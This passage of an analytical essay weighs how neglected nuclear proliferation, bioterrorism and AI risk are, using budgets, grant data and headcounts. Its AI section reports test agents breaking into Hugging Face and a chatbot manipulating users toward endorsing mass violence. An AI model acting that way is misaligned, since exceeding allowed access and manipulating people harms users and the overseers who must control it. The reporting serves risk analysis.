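South Korea and Poland are treaty members that rely on American protection. In recent polls, 70% or more of South Koreans have wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, though support tends to fall when pollsters mention sanctions. President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility in January 2023. Three months later, the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the treaty. In March 2025, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. The debate there has mostly been about being protected by French nuclear weapons or hosting American ones.

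South Korea is much closer to a bomb than Poland. It has a large nuclear industry and accurate missiles but no plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, so it would probably need a few years. Poland doesn't yet have a nuclear power station. Building a bomb would risk the trade and alliances that both countries depend on for security, so talk of one may be partly a way to get firmer promises from the United States. Such talk got South Korea firmer promises in 2023. But if American promises lost their credibility, the restraint they have produced since the 1970s could weaken quickly, however well inspectors did their work.

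### War between countries that already have the bomb

The danger of nuclear war among the nine states that have nuclear weapons is separate from the danger that a tenth will acquire them. New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, addressed only the first. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), its expiry left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century.

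The treaty had already lost much of its value. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and ended the required data exchanges, though both sides said they were observing the treaty's limits. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. An American official quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) replied that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", because it ignored China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons.

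The Kremlin said in February that both sides wanted talks soon, but six months later none were under way, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held the three powers' first summit. They agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of weapons, but announced no limits, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and China wants them to make deep cuts first. Xi called on all countries to uphold the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

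War between the existing nuclear powers carries most of the catastrophic risk. The United States and Russia own nearly 90% of the world's warheads, and a full-scale war between them could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and more through hunger afterwards. A new nuclear state with ten bombs could kill millions, a horrific toll but far less than a tenth of humanity.

The spread of nuclear weapons matters mainly because it creates more ways for a larger war to start. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could fight, and 25 would form 300, although most of those pairs would have no quarrel. Suppose, as a guess, that each new nuclear state brings a 2% chance per century of a small nuclear war, and that one such war in twenty draws in the great powers. One more nuclear state would then add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a great nuclear war, and the 16 extra states in Kennedy's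 worst case would add about 1.6. On these guesses, preventing the outcome he forecast was worth a great deal, but preventing one more state from getting nuclear weapons is worth much less than modestly reducing the risk of war between Russia and the United States.

India and Pakistan complicate this division. Neither had the bomb in 1963, and they fought each other as recently as May 2025, so some of today's risk of nuclear war comes from past proliferation.

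### Billions for arsenals, millions for private work

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that the nine nuclear states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, including $57 billion by the United States. Governments spend far less on reducing the danger. The American agency that maintains the warheads separately budgets more than $2 billion a year for non-proliferation. Adding the Nunn-Lugar program and the IAEA's verification work brings the total to perhaps $3 billion, not counting diplomats or intelligence services.

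Some people would count part of the spending on arsenals as protection. If American weapons keep Japan and South Korea from building their own, treating 1% of American arsenal spending as non-proliferation work adds $570 million. Others think new weapons make war more likely and would subtract the money instead. Reporting the two totals separately is clearer.

Private funding is tiny by comparison and has fallen. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of grants:

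| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

The total fell by two-thirds from its peak in 2018 to 2021, the latest year in the series. Starting from the peak makes the decline look steeper, since the total fell by about 40% from 2016 to 2021.

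The MacArthur Foundation, which estimated that it supplied about 45% of this money, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. It had made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million over four decades, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* reports over $30 million in final grants from 2020 to 2023. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, the largest share, $9.2 million when the article was written, went to groups that maintain dialogue on nuclear issues.

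MacArthur's exit is good evidence that one very ambitious aim was out of reach, but much weaker evidence about smaller ones. The foundation aimed to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, from the Arms Control Association, a former MacArthur grantee, reports that the board decided there was "no longer a line of sight" to that goal. The outside evaluation behind the decision assessed that strategy, not the field as a whole.

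How neglected the field looks to a donor depends on whether they compare their grant with private funding or government spending. A $10 million grant would increase private funding by 37% from its 2021 level, but would add only about 0.3% to the $3 billion that governments spend. If returns are logarithmic, the grant's estimated value is about a hundred times higher when calculated from the private total. That total is the better guide for work that governments can't easily do themselves, such as criticising their own plans or holding unofficial talks with an enemy, but a poor guide for buying detectors.

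### The five tests

The main reasons only nine states have nuclear weapons are reasonably clear, but nobody can say how many more countries would seek them if one of those reasons no longer held. Countries that never wanted the weapons need little attention. South Korea, Japan and others that could build them hold back partly because of alliances. Those alliances depend on troops, money and credible promises, so much of the restraint wouldn't last without continuing effort.

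Inspectors can measure the remaining risk well in most countries and very poorly in a few. They track declared material around the world, but they have had no access to North Korea since 2009 or to Iran's most important stock since June 2025. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of bomb-usable material within about a month, but in Iran it has been unable to check for more than sixteen months. That gap is at least widely known, whereas a secret programme like Iraq's in the 1980s would be harder to notice in time.

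Inspectors can recover lost knowledge about a country's nuclear material if its government helps them. When South Africa opened its records, inspectors took about two years to conclude that it had declared all its material. Reversing the spread of nuclear weapons is much harder. Nine of the ten countries that have built them still have them.

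## Is bioterrorism neglected when governments spend billions on biodefence?

The White House asked Congress for $11.3 billion for biodefence in the 2023 budget year, nearly forty times what the world spends on planetary defence. Most of it was for hospitals, medicines and disease research that a country also needs against natural outbreaks. Only a small part was for stopping people from making or releasing a dangerous germ. Bioterrorism can therefore look well funded or neglected, depending on which programmes one counts.

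### What counts as biodefence

The figure comes from the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023). Sixteen departments and agencies listed every programme that supported the national biodefence strategy. If a programme also had other purposes, they estimated what share of its money to count.

| Purpose | Requested for 2023 |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | $5,861 million |
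| Response | $1,209 million |
| Surveillance and detection | $635 million |
| Prevention | $264 million |
| Recovery | $204 million |
| Threat awareness | $200 million |
| Not categorised | $2,898 million |

Prevention gets about 2% of the total in this breakdown, although the summary of the same document gives 6%. The share was also low from 2001 to 2007. FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports that only 2% of the more than $36 billion the United States spent or allocated in that period was for preventing other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons.

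Sorting the money by type of danger gives a similar result. Of the $12.5 billion for health security in the 2015 budget proposal, $7.7 billion was for general programmes covering many kinds of emergency, $1.5 billion for biodefence, $0.9 billion for pandemic flu and other emerging diseases, and the rest for nuclear, radiological and chemical dangers. Sell and Watson (2013) used different categories for the 2014 budget and found $6.69 billion for civilian biodefence, of which only $835 million was for programmes with no other purpose. Leader's Edge (2025) counts the whole budgets of the agencies involved, which gives more than $20 billion for 2024.

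None of these totals shows how much is spent on defending against an engineered pandemic. That amount must be less than the total for biodefence alone, because much of the biodefence money pays for protection against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person.

Ignoring general preparedness would also be a mistake, since a hospital that can cope with a bad flu season would be useful after an attack. If we guess that a dollar of other biodefence spending reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic a twentieth as much as a dollar of prevention, the 2023 budget is equivalent to about $810 million of prevention spending. That is three times the actual prevention budget but a fourteenth of the headline figure.

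### Four people in Geneva

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a support unit instead of an inspectorate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) pointed out that in 2017 the unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million. Member states agreed in 2022 to add a fourth post to the unit. The treaty now costs them roughly $2 million a year, including meetings, while the chemical weapons organisation costs more than €80 million.

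Governments also pay for some work outside the treaty's regular budget. Canada's 2026 agreement to strengthen the treaty in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region is worth 4.5 million Canadian dollars over three years, according to the Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026). The project's yearly funding equals about half the treaty's own annual budget.

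The chemical weapons body needs more money because it inspects factories and has checked the destruction of huge stockpiles. Members of the biological treaty have never agreed to inspections, partly because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. Ten times the money would not by itself give the unit the right to enter a laboratory. A working group is trying to strengthen the treaty by a December 2026 deadline. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the group still had much to do in August.

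CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as people feared. The evidence is mostly that few violations are known, but the worst one stayed secret for years. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, in a programme that lasted until 1992. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

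### Few deaths so far

Terrorists have achieved much less with biological weapons than states have. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, sought them to cause human extinction. Its members released germs or toxins several times in the early 1990s, apparently without killing anyone. They then turned to nerve gas, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

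In 2001, someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, the attack shows that biodefence also creates a risk, not reflected in its budgets, by giving more people access to dangerous germs.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, in which the anthrax letters were the only attack that killed anyone. A separate list of 24 biological crimes from 1990 to 2015 includes one death. States have killed far more people with biological weapons. One Japanese attack in China during the Second World War started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000.

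Bioterrorism could be a serious danger even though it caused only five deaths in four decades, because future attacks may be much larger than past ones. Studies have found that casualties from terrorism and war follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but not nearly as rare as one might expect. For chemical and biological terrorism, the chance that an attack with any victims has more than x of them is roughly 1/√x. Among 1,000 such attacks, about 32 would have more than 1,000 victims, and one would have more than a million.

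If all the victims die and no attack can kill more than eight billion people, the one attack in a thousand that kills over a million accounts for more than 99% of the expected deaths. There would still be a 90% chance that none of the first 100 deadly attacks was that large.

Nobody knows whether the curve extends that far. The number of people anthrax or nerve gas can kill depends on how much the attacker releases, whereas a contagious disease can keep spreading from a single case. The small attacks on record are therefore weak evidence for or against the risk of an engineered pandemic. The 1918 influenza is a better guide to how much harm a contagious disease can do, but not to how likely anyone is to release one.

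### Pricing an extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the chance that a pandemic or biological weapons would cause human extinction, then calculated how much it would cost to reduce that chance.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance per century | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| A survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks | 0.05–2% | $0.13–5 |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous viruses | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–1,600 |
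| Power laws for terrorism and war | 0.005–0.014% | $18–50 |

The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. The survey answers were informal guesses, with a median of 0.05% for natural pandemics. For the second estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie start from a yearly chance of 0.016–0.8% that research causes a pandemic. They assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 leads to an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

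They assume that $250 billion would keep the world's health systems at minimum international standards for a century and cut the extinction risk by 1%. They also assume the future holds about 10¹⁶ life-years, roughly a population of ten billion for another 1.6 million years. At the top of the second range, where the extinction risk is 0.00008, the cost per life-year is $250 billion ÷ (0.00008 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or about $31.

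Their estimate for terrorism is probably much too high. They assume one attack a year and apply the power law, which describes only attacks with victims, but only one incident in 42 on their list killed anyone. Using that rate would cut the estimate about fortyfold and raise the lowest cost in the last row from $18 to just under $800 per life-year.

That would still be cheap, because the result depends mainly on counting people in the very distant future. Discounting future benefits at 5% a year raises the cost based on the power laws to $190,000–500,000 per life-year. Rich countries usually consider up to about $100,000 per life-year reasonable for health care. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that, at that discount rate, ordinary health spending is better value on their two lower estimates of the risk.

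Their cost table leaves out catastrophes that kill millions without causing extinction, which may provide a stronger case. They cite a range of 4–80 million deaths if ordinary flu viruses escaped from a laboratory, and assume that better health systems would prevent 20% of the deaths from attacks. Applying both figures to their range for research pandemics gives an undiscounted cost of $390 to $390,000 per life-year. The geometric mean of that range is about $12,000, without counting people born thousands of years from now.

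### Money after each scare

American biodefence spending rose quickly after the anthrax letters. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the government had spent or allocated nearly $50 billion by the 2009 budget year, mainly to develop and buy vaccines and medicines. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* reports that yearly health-security funding had fallen by about $1 billion since 2010.

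COVID-19 brought large emergency funds, and the White House asked for another $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, which Congress never approved. In March 2024, Congress took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money but raised some preparedness budgets, including $15 million more for the national medical stockpile, according to Axios (2024).

Biodefence spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025, according to an analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). The Trump administration had proposed much deeper cuts than Congress accepted. For 2026, it requested $4.3 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Congress provided $9.1 billion, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools. For 2027,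 the administration has proposed cutting the national institute for infectious disease research from $6.5 billion to $4.75 billion, according to ASM's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page*.

Staff cuts went deeper. Former officials told reporters that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, and that at times during the next administration nobody there worked on it full-time. The White House pandemic office lost all its staff, and the administration revived it when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* argues that every administration organises this work differently, and that this one moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council. That is a fair reason not to judge by organisation charts, but it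 doesn't show that the council has enough specialists.

ASPR (2026), the American preparedness agency, estimates that vaccines, medicines and similar defences will require $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, and that about half of that would be unfunded if funding stays at the level proposed for 2026. The estimate doesn't account for competing priorities, comes from people who would spend the money, and includes chemical and nuclear threats. The main cost is maintaining existing defences.

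### Screening DNA orders

Some of the cheapest ways to prevent bioterrorism are rules. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which screen each order for dangerous sequences and vet the customer. So far, these checks have been voluntary. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip the checks can win the orders that careful ones refuse.

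In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 DNA screening rules. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded scientists will have to buy from certified suppliers, and those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy also covers new benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. It takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded buyers. Bills to cover them are still before Congress.

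王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the new US policy on synthetic DNA gives most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) without enough money to do it. In the same article, the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out that American rules don't apply abroad, and she wants more spent on vaccines and hospitals as well. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers.

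The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA companies, signed an open letter for mandatory DNA screening in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). But few people do the detailed work. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesis machines. They are recruiting for such work, so they have a reason to stress the gap. They also say that new technology could make screening less reliable, in which case they would give it lower priority.

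### Sewage, masks and mirror bacteria

Early detection and protective equipment would help against both natural and engineered diseases. Doctors may take weeks to notice a new disease if its first symptoms resemble flu. Laboratories can look for it sooner by reading all the genetic material in sewage and checking for any sequence that is becoming more common, even one nobody has seen before. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak four weeks earlier means finding it at a sixteenth of the size. Most such systems are small projects, and routine surveillance mainly covers known diseases.

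A good reusable mask protects against germs in the air whether or not anyone has identified them. If we assume 50 million essential workers and $30 per mask, equipping them all would cost $1.5 billion, less than 5% of the gap that ASPR estimates. The stockpile also needs upkeep. The United States handed out tens of millions of masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, replaced few of them, and ran short in 2020.

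The danger from mirror bacteria attracted almost no work until recently. The molecules of all known life have a particular handedness, as gloves do, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, and recommended that nobody create them. The scientists thought mirror life was at least a decade away, and some of them had been working towards it.

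Critics consider the threat speculative because mirror bacteria might find little to eat, and they worry that restrictions could hold back useful research on mirror-molecule medicines. Even so, agreeing not to build something is much easier before anyone has built it or depends on it. A few researchers and meetings could make a large difference to this risk, but not to a national vaccine programme.

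### Can AI help a beginner?

Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that lack of skill has been an important barrier, and AI might lower it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots lacked the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus.

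Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. But Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with chatbots did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling all the tasks suggests that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

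The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder. But the participants had only four hours of training in using chatbots and could consult them only during sessions. The trial also did not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, who may be the more dangerous user.

A later analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. More accurate models would help beginners little if they had failed only because they lacked hands-on practice, but could help a good deal more if wrong advice had also held them back. By June 2026, AI systems were outperforming virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But chatbots had also scored well on such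 questions before the 2025 trial, so high scores don't show how beginners would do in a laboratory. Repeating the trial with current models would be a better test, and it would need more participants or easier tasks.

Scientists disagree about how soon AI could make biological attacks much more dangerous. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks told reporters that the ultimate fears "are a ways out", which leaves time to prepare. AI companies try to block dangerous requests, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, seemed to lack the same protections. OpenAI competes with the makers of those models, so independent tests would be more convincing.

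### The five tests

Bioterrorism does poorly on the tests for a solved problem. People know roughly why attacks have killed so few people: hardly any groups want to cause a pandemic, and any group that might want one has lacked the skill. Nobody can say how much of the restraint comes from the treaty banning biological weapons, from fear of infecting one's own side, or from luck.

These barriers might not last even if budgets stayed the same, because new technology can make it easier to engineer a pandemic. Preparedness also declines as medicines expire and trained staff leave.

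Nobody measures the remaining risk well. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of thousands. The American policy on screening DNA orders should improve one small part of this measurement, because NIST is supposed to test whether suppliers catch dangerous orders.

A secret weapons programme could go unnoticed for years, as the Soviet one did. An outbreak would become obvious much sooner, but possibly only after it had reached several countries. Rebuilding defences at that point would be slow. Companies produced COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, faster than ever before, but well over a million people had died by then.

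## Is AI risk still neglected in 2026?

AI risk includes deliberate misuse and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or switch off systems that pursue unintended aims. Some experts doubt that either kind of catastrophe is close. Yann LeCun, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, thinks that language models like the one in ChatGPT won't lead to human-level intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary laws and safeguards to keep up.

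Small failures of control have already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general says the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are a plaintiff's claims, and the break-in was far from a global catastrophe. Still, it is harder now than in 2017 to call the whole concern speculative.

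### From $9 million to more than $100 million

One estimate puts the world's total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. Toby Ord's figure for 2020 was $10–50 million. Grant records and some guesswork give a fuller picture of 2023:

| Who paid | AI safety spending in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | $46 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million |
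| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million |
| Four AI companies, for their safety teams | $32 million |
| Universities and public research grants | $11 million |

The total is about $120 million, after allowing for a few million dollars that Open Philanthropy gave to organizations listed in other rows. This is about thirteen times the 2017 figure, although some of the rise may come from counting more kinds of work.

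The company figure is the least reliable. The analyst behind it guessed that four companies had between 25 and 95 safety researchers altogether, multiplied that by typical salaries, and doubled the result to cover overheads. This probably misses much of the cost of computing power for safety experiments. The table also leaves out government spending. In April 2023, Britain announced £100 million for the team that became its AI Security Institute. That is about as much as everyone in the table spent in a year, though Britain planned to spend it over more than one year.

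### Counting people

The best-known headcount found about 400 people working full-time on AI risk in 2022, of whom 300 did technical research and 100 worked on policy and other non-technical questions. By 2025, the same analyst counted about 1,100, as technical staff had doubled to about 600 and non-technical staff had grown fivefold to about 500.

For the 2025 count, the analyst used web searches and an AI research tool to find 115 organisations, then estimated each one's staff numbers from its website. Readers soon pointed out that the count was too low in some places and too high in others. The list omits many Chinese groups and many academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. It also includes 25 people from a Cambridge research centre, though someone who works there thought only about a quarter of them belonged. One organisation appears twice, once with 10 people and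 once with 40.

The largest gap is probably inside the AI companies. The technical list counts 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, 90 in total. A newer and even rougher estimate comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which looked at the companies' staffing and concluded that the people focused on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Olson meant this as a criticism, but a large airliner seats 300–400 people, three or four times the list's total for the companies.

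Any count of company staff also depends on who qualifies as a safety worker. For example, an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. If the companies had 400 safety workers in 2025, the field had about 1,400 in total. If it kept growing by 40% a year, its average rate since 2022, it has about 2,000 now.

### The richest charity in America

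The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, valued its stake in the company at about $167 billion in its tax filing for 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The stake makes it the largest American charity by assets. It began 2025 with about $14 million.

Its promises, its decisions and its payments differ by orders of magnitude:

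| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded in 2025 | $41 million | Almost all for community groups |
| Paid in 2026 | Several hundred million dollars | All programmes |
| Approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | All programmes |
| Pledged, with no deadline | $25 billion | Disease research and "AI resilience" |

The two figures for 2026 come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation seems to be keeping to the plan it announced in March to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

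Hardly any of the 2025 money went towards preventing a catastrophe. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) says that $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that these included journalism groups and dance companies, and that few specialised in technology.

In June 2026, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for its AI resilience programme. He lists four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If each gets a quarter, model safety would receive about $33 million. That is 3% of the $1 billion, but more than a quarter of what the whole field spent in 2023.

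The other grants announced so far are mostly for medicine and local charities, which may be excellent uses of money but don't make AI safety less neglected. The foundation gave $100 million to a first set of life science projects, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Another $50 million is going to 163 local nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

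The $25 billion could change the field even if most of it goes elsewhere. If half goes to AI resilience and a quarter of that half to model safety, spread over ten years, model safety would get about $310 million a year, two and a half times the field's entire spending in 2023. The foundation is not obliged to divide the money this way. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, joined its board in September. His appointment may influence the choice.

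The foundation's $1 billion is separate from the $1 billion that the company OpenAI promised in September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, that pledge consists of subsidised access to the company's own cybersecurity tools, training and technical support. This is a discount rather than a grant, and it costs OpenAI less than $1 billion if the customers wouldn't have paid full price.

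### Older funders and expected fortunes

Coefficient Giving had given about $336 million for AI safety by around 2024, or 12% of all its grants, and was probably the world's largest AI safety funder in 2023. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving supports a single group, Redwood Research, with a $36 million grant. That is more than three-quarters of what it gave the whole field in 2023, although the grant may cover several years.

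Government teams are still small. The 2025 headcount lists 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American equivalent. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) says that all three need outside experts to carry out even their basic duties. The European office was due to gain legal power over the most advanced models in August 2026, whereas the British and American teams test models only if the companies agree.

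The companies also pay for some outside research. The fund they set up for this with several philanthropists in 2023 has just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. According to a report cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), OpenAI is on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, which works out to about $10 million every two hours.

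Much larger gifts may follow when OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan notes that this projection depends on both companies listing. The $40 billion also covers giving to all causes. If 1% went to AI safety, it would add $400 million a year. OpenAI's listing is not expected before 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, and Anthropic was still preparing its own in November, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*.

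### Is the field crowded now?

Spending rose thirteenfold from 2017 to 2023. If returns were logarithmic and nothing else had changed, an extra dollar would have achieved a thirteenth as much in 2023 as in 2017. The new foundation money would reduce the effect of an extra dollar further. Someone who chose AI safety in 2017 because hardly anyone worked on it can't rely on that reason today.

But "crowded" is too strong. The field's $120 million in 2023 was less than half of what the world spends each year on planetary defence, where the largest danger is mostly dealt with. American biodefence gets about ninety times as much as AI risk did that year. Even a field of 2,000 people with several hundred million dollars a year would be small for a problem that some of its researchers consider a threat to human survival.

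Results from small projects are better evidence of what an extra dollar would achieve than these totals are. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested whether chatbots would try to talk people into harmful beliefs. According to Founders Pledge, Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused direct requests for the same thing. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI, so it has a reason to present the work well, and Google might have found the fault by itself. Manipulation by chatbots is also only loosely related to humans losing control of AI. Even so, a small outside team apparently changed a product that many people use, which would be surprising if no easy opportunities were left.

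### Six thousand to one

People often argue that AI risk is still neglected because safety work receives far less money than AI itself. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. That total is about 6,000 times what the safety field spent in 2023, and 725 times the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation approved for all its programmes.

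The ratio has the same weakness as the comparison with ice cream. If the four companies cancelled half their data centres, the ratio would fall by half, but safety researchers would learn just as much from their next experiment. The value of that experiment depends on which questions are still open and how much harm the answers could prevent. The companies will also use many of the data centres for ordinary work, such as answering customers' questions.

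The growth of AI spending is more informative than its size. As spending grows, companies buy more computing power, which usually means more capable systems, more copies of them and more uses, so there is more behaviour to check. Companies can also pay more for the engineers safety groups want to hire, so the same grant buys less safety work. The need for safety work may therefore be growing, perhaps faster than the amount being done.

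Suppose that making AI safe takes 40 units of work today, and researchers have done 10. Every few years, the work they have done doubles, while the work needed triples:

| Period | Work done | Work needed | Share done | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 40 | 25% | 30 |
| After one | 20 | 120 | 17% | 100 |
| After two | 40 | 360 | 11% | 320 |
| After three | 80 | 1,080 | 7% | 1,000 |

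By the end, the field is eight times larger but further behind than ever. Someone who looked only at its size would say it was no longer neglected, even though the neglect is much worse when measured by the shortfall.

A growing shortfall doesn't necessarily make each unit of work worth more. On the exponential curve used earlier for problems A and B, with the work needed as the size of the job, the next unit solves about 1.9% of the problem at the start but only 0.7% after one period, because the job has grown. The next unit then prevents more harm than before only if the stakes have grown as well. If the expected harm has also tripled, it prevents about 9% more than it did at the start. So people who say that AI is outrunning safety work need a separate argument that extra money would do more good than it used to.

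Nobody has measured how fast the necessary work is growing, and tripling is only an illustration. Earlier work seems to lose value quickly. A test result applies to one model, and companies replace their models within months. Founders Pledge also reports that the same model can get different scores on the same test because researchers don't record the conditions, which makes it hard to build on old results. But researchers can reuse some methods, and AI systems can do a growing share of the safety work. If they do enough, the work done could grow faster than the work needed.

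### Neglect within the field

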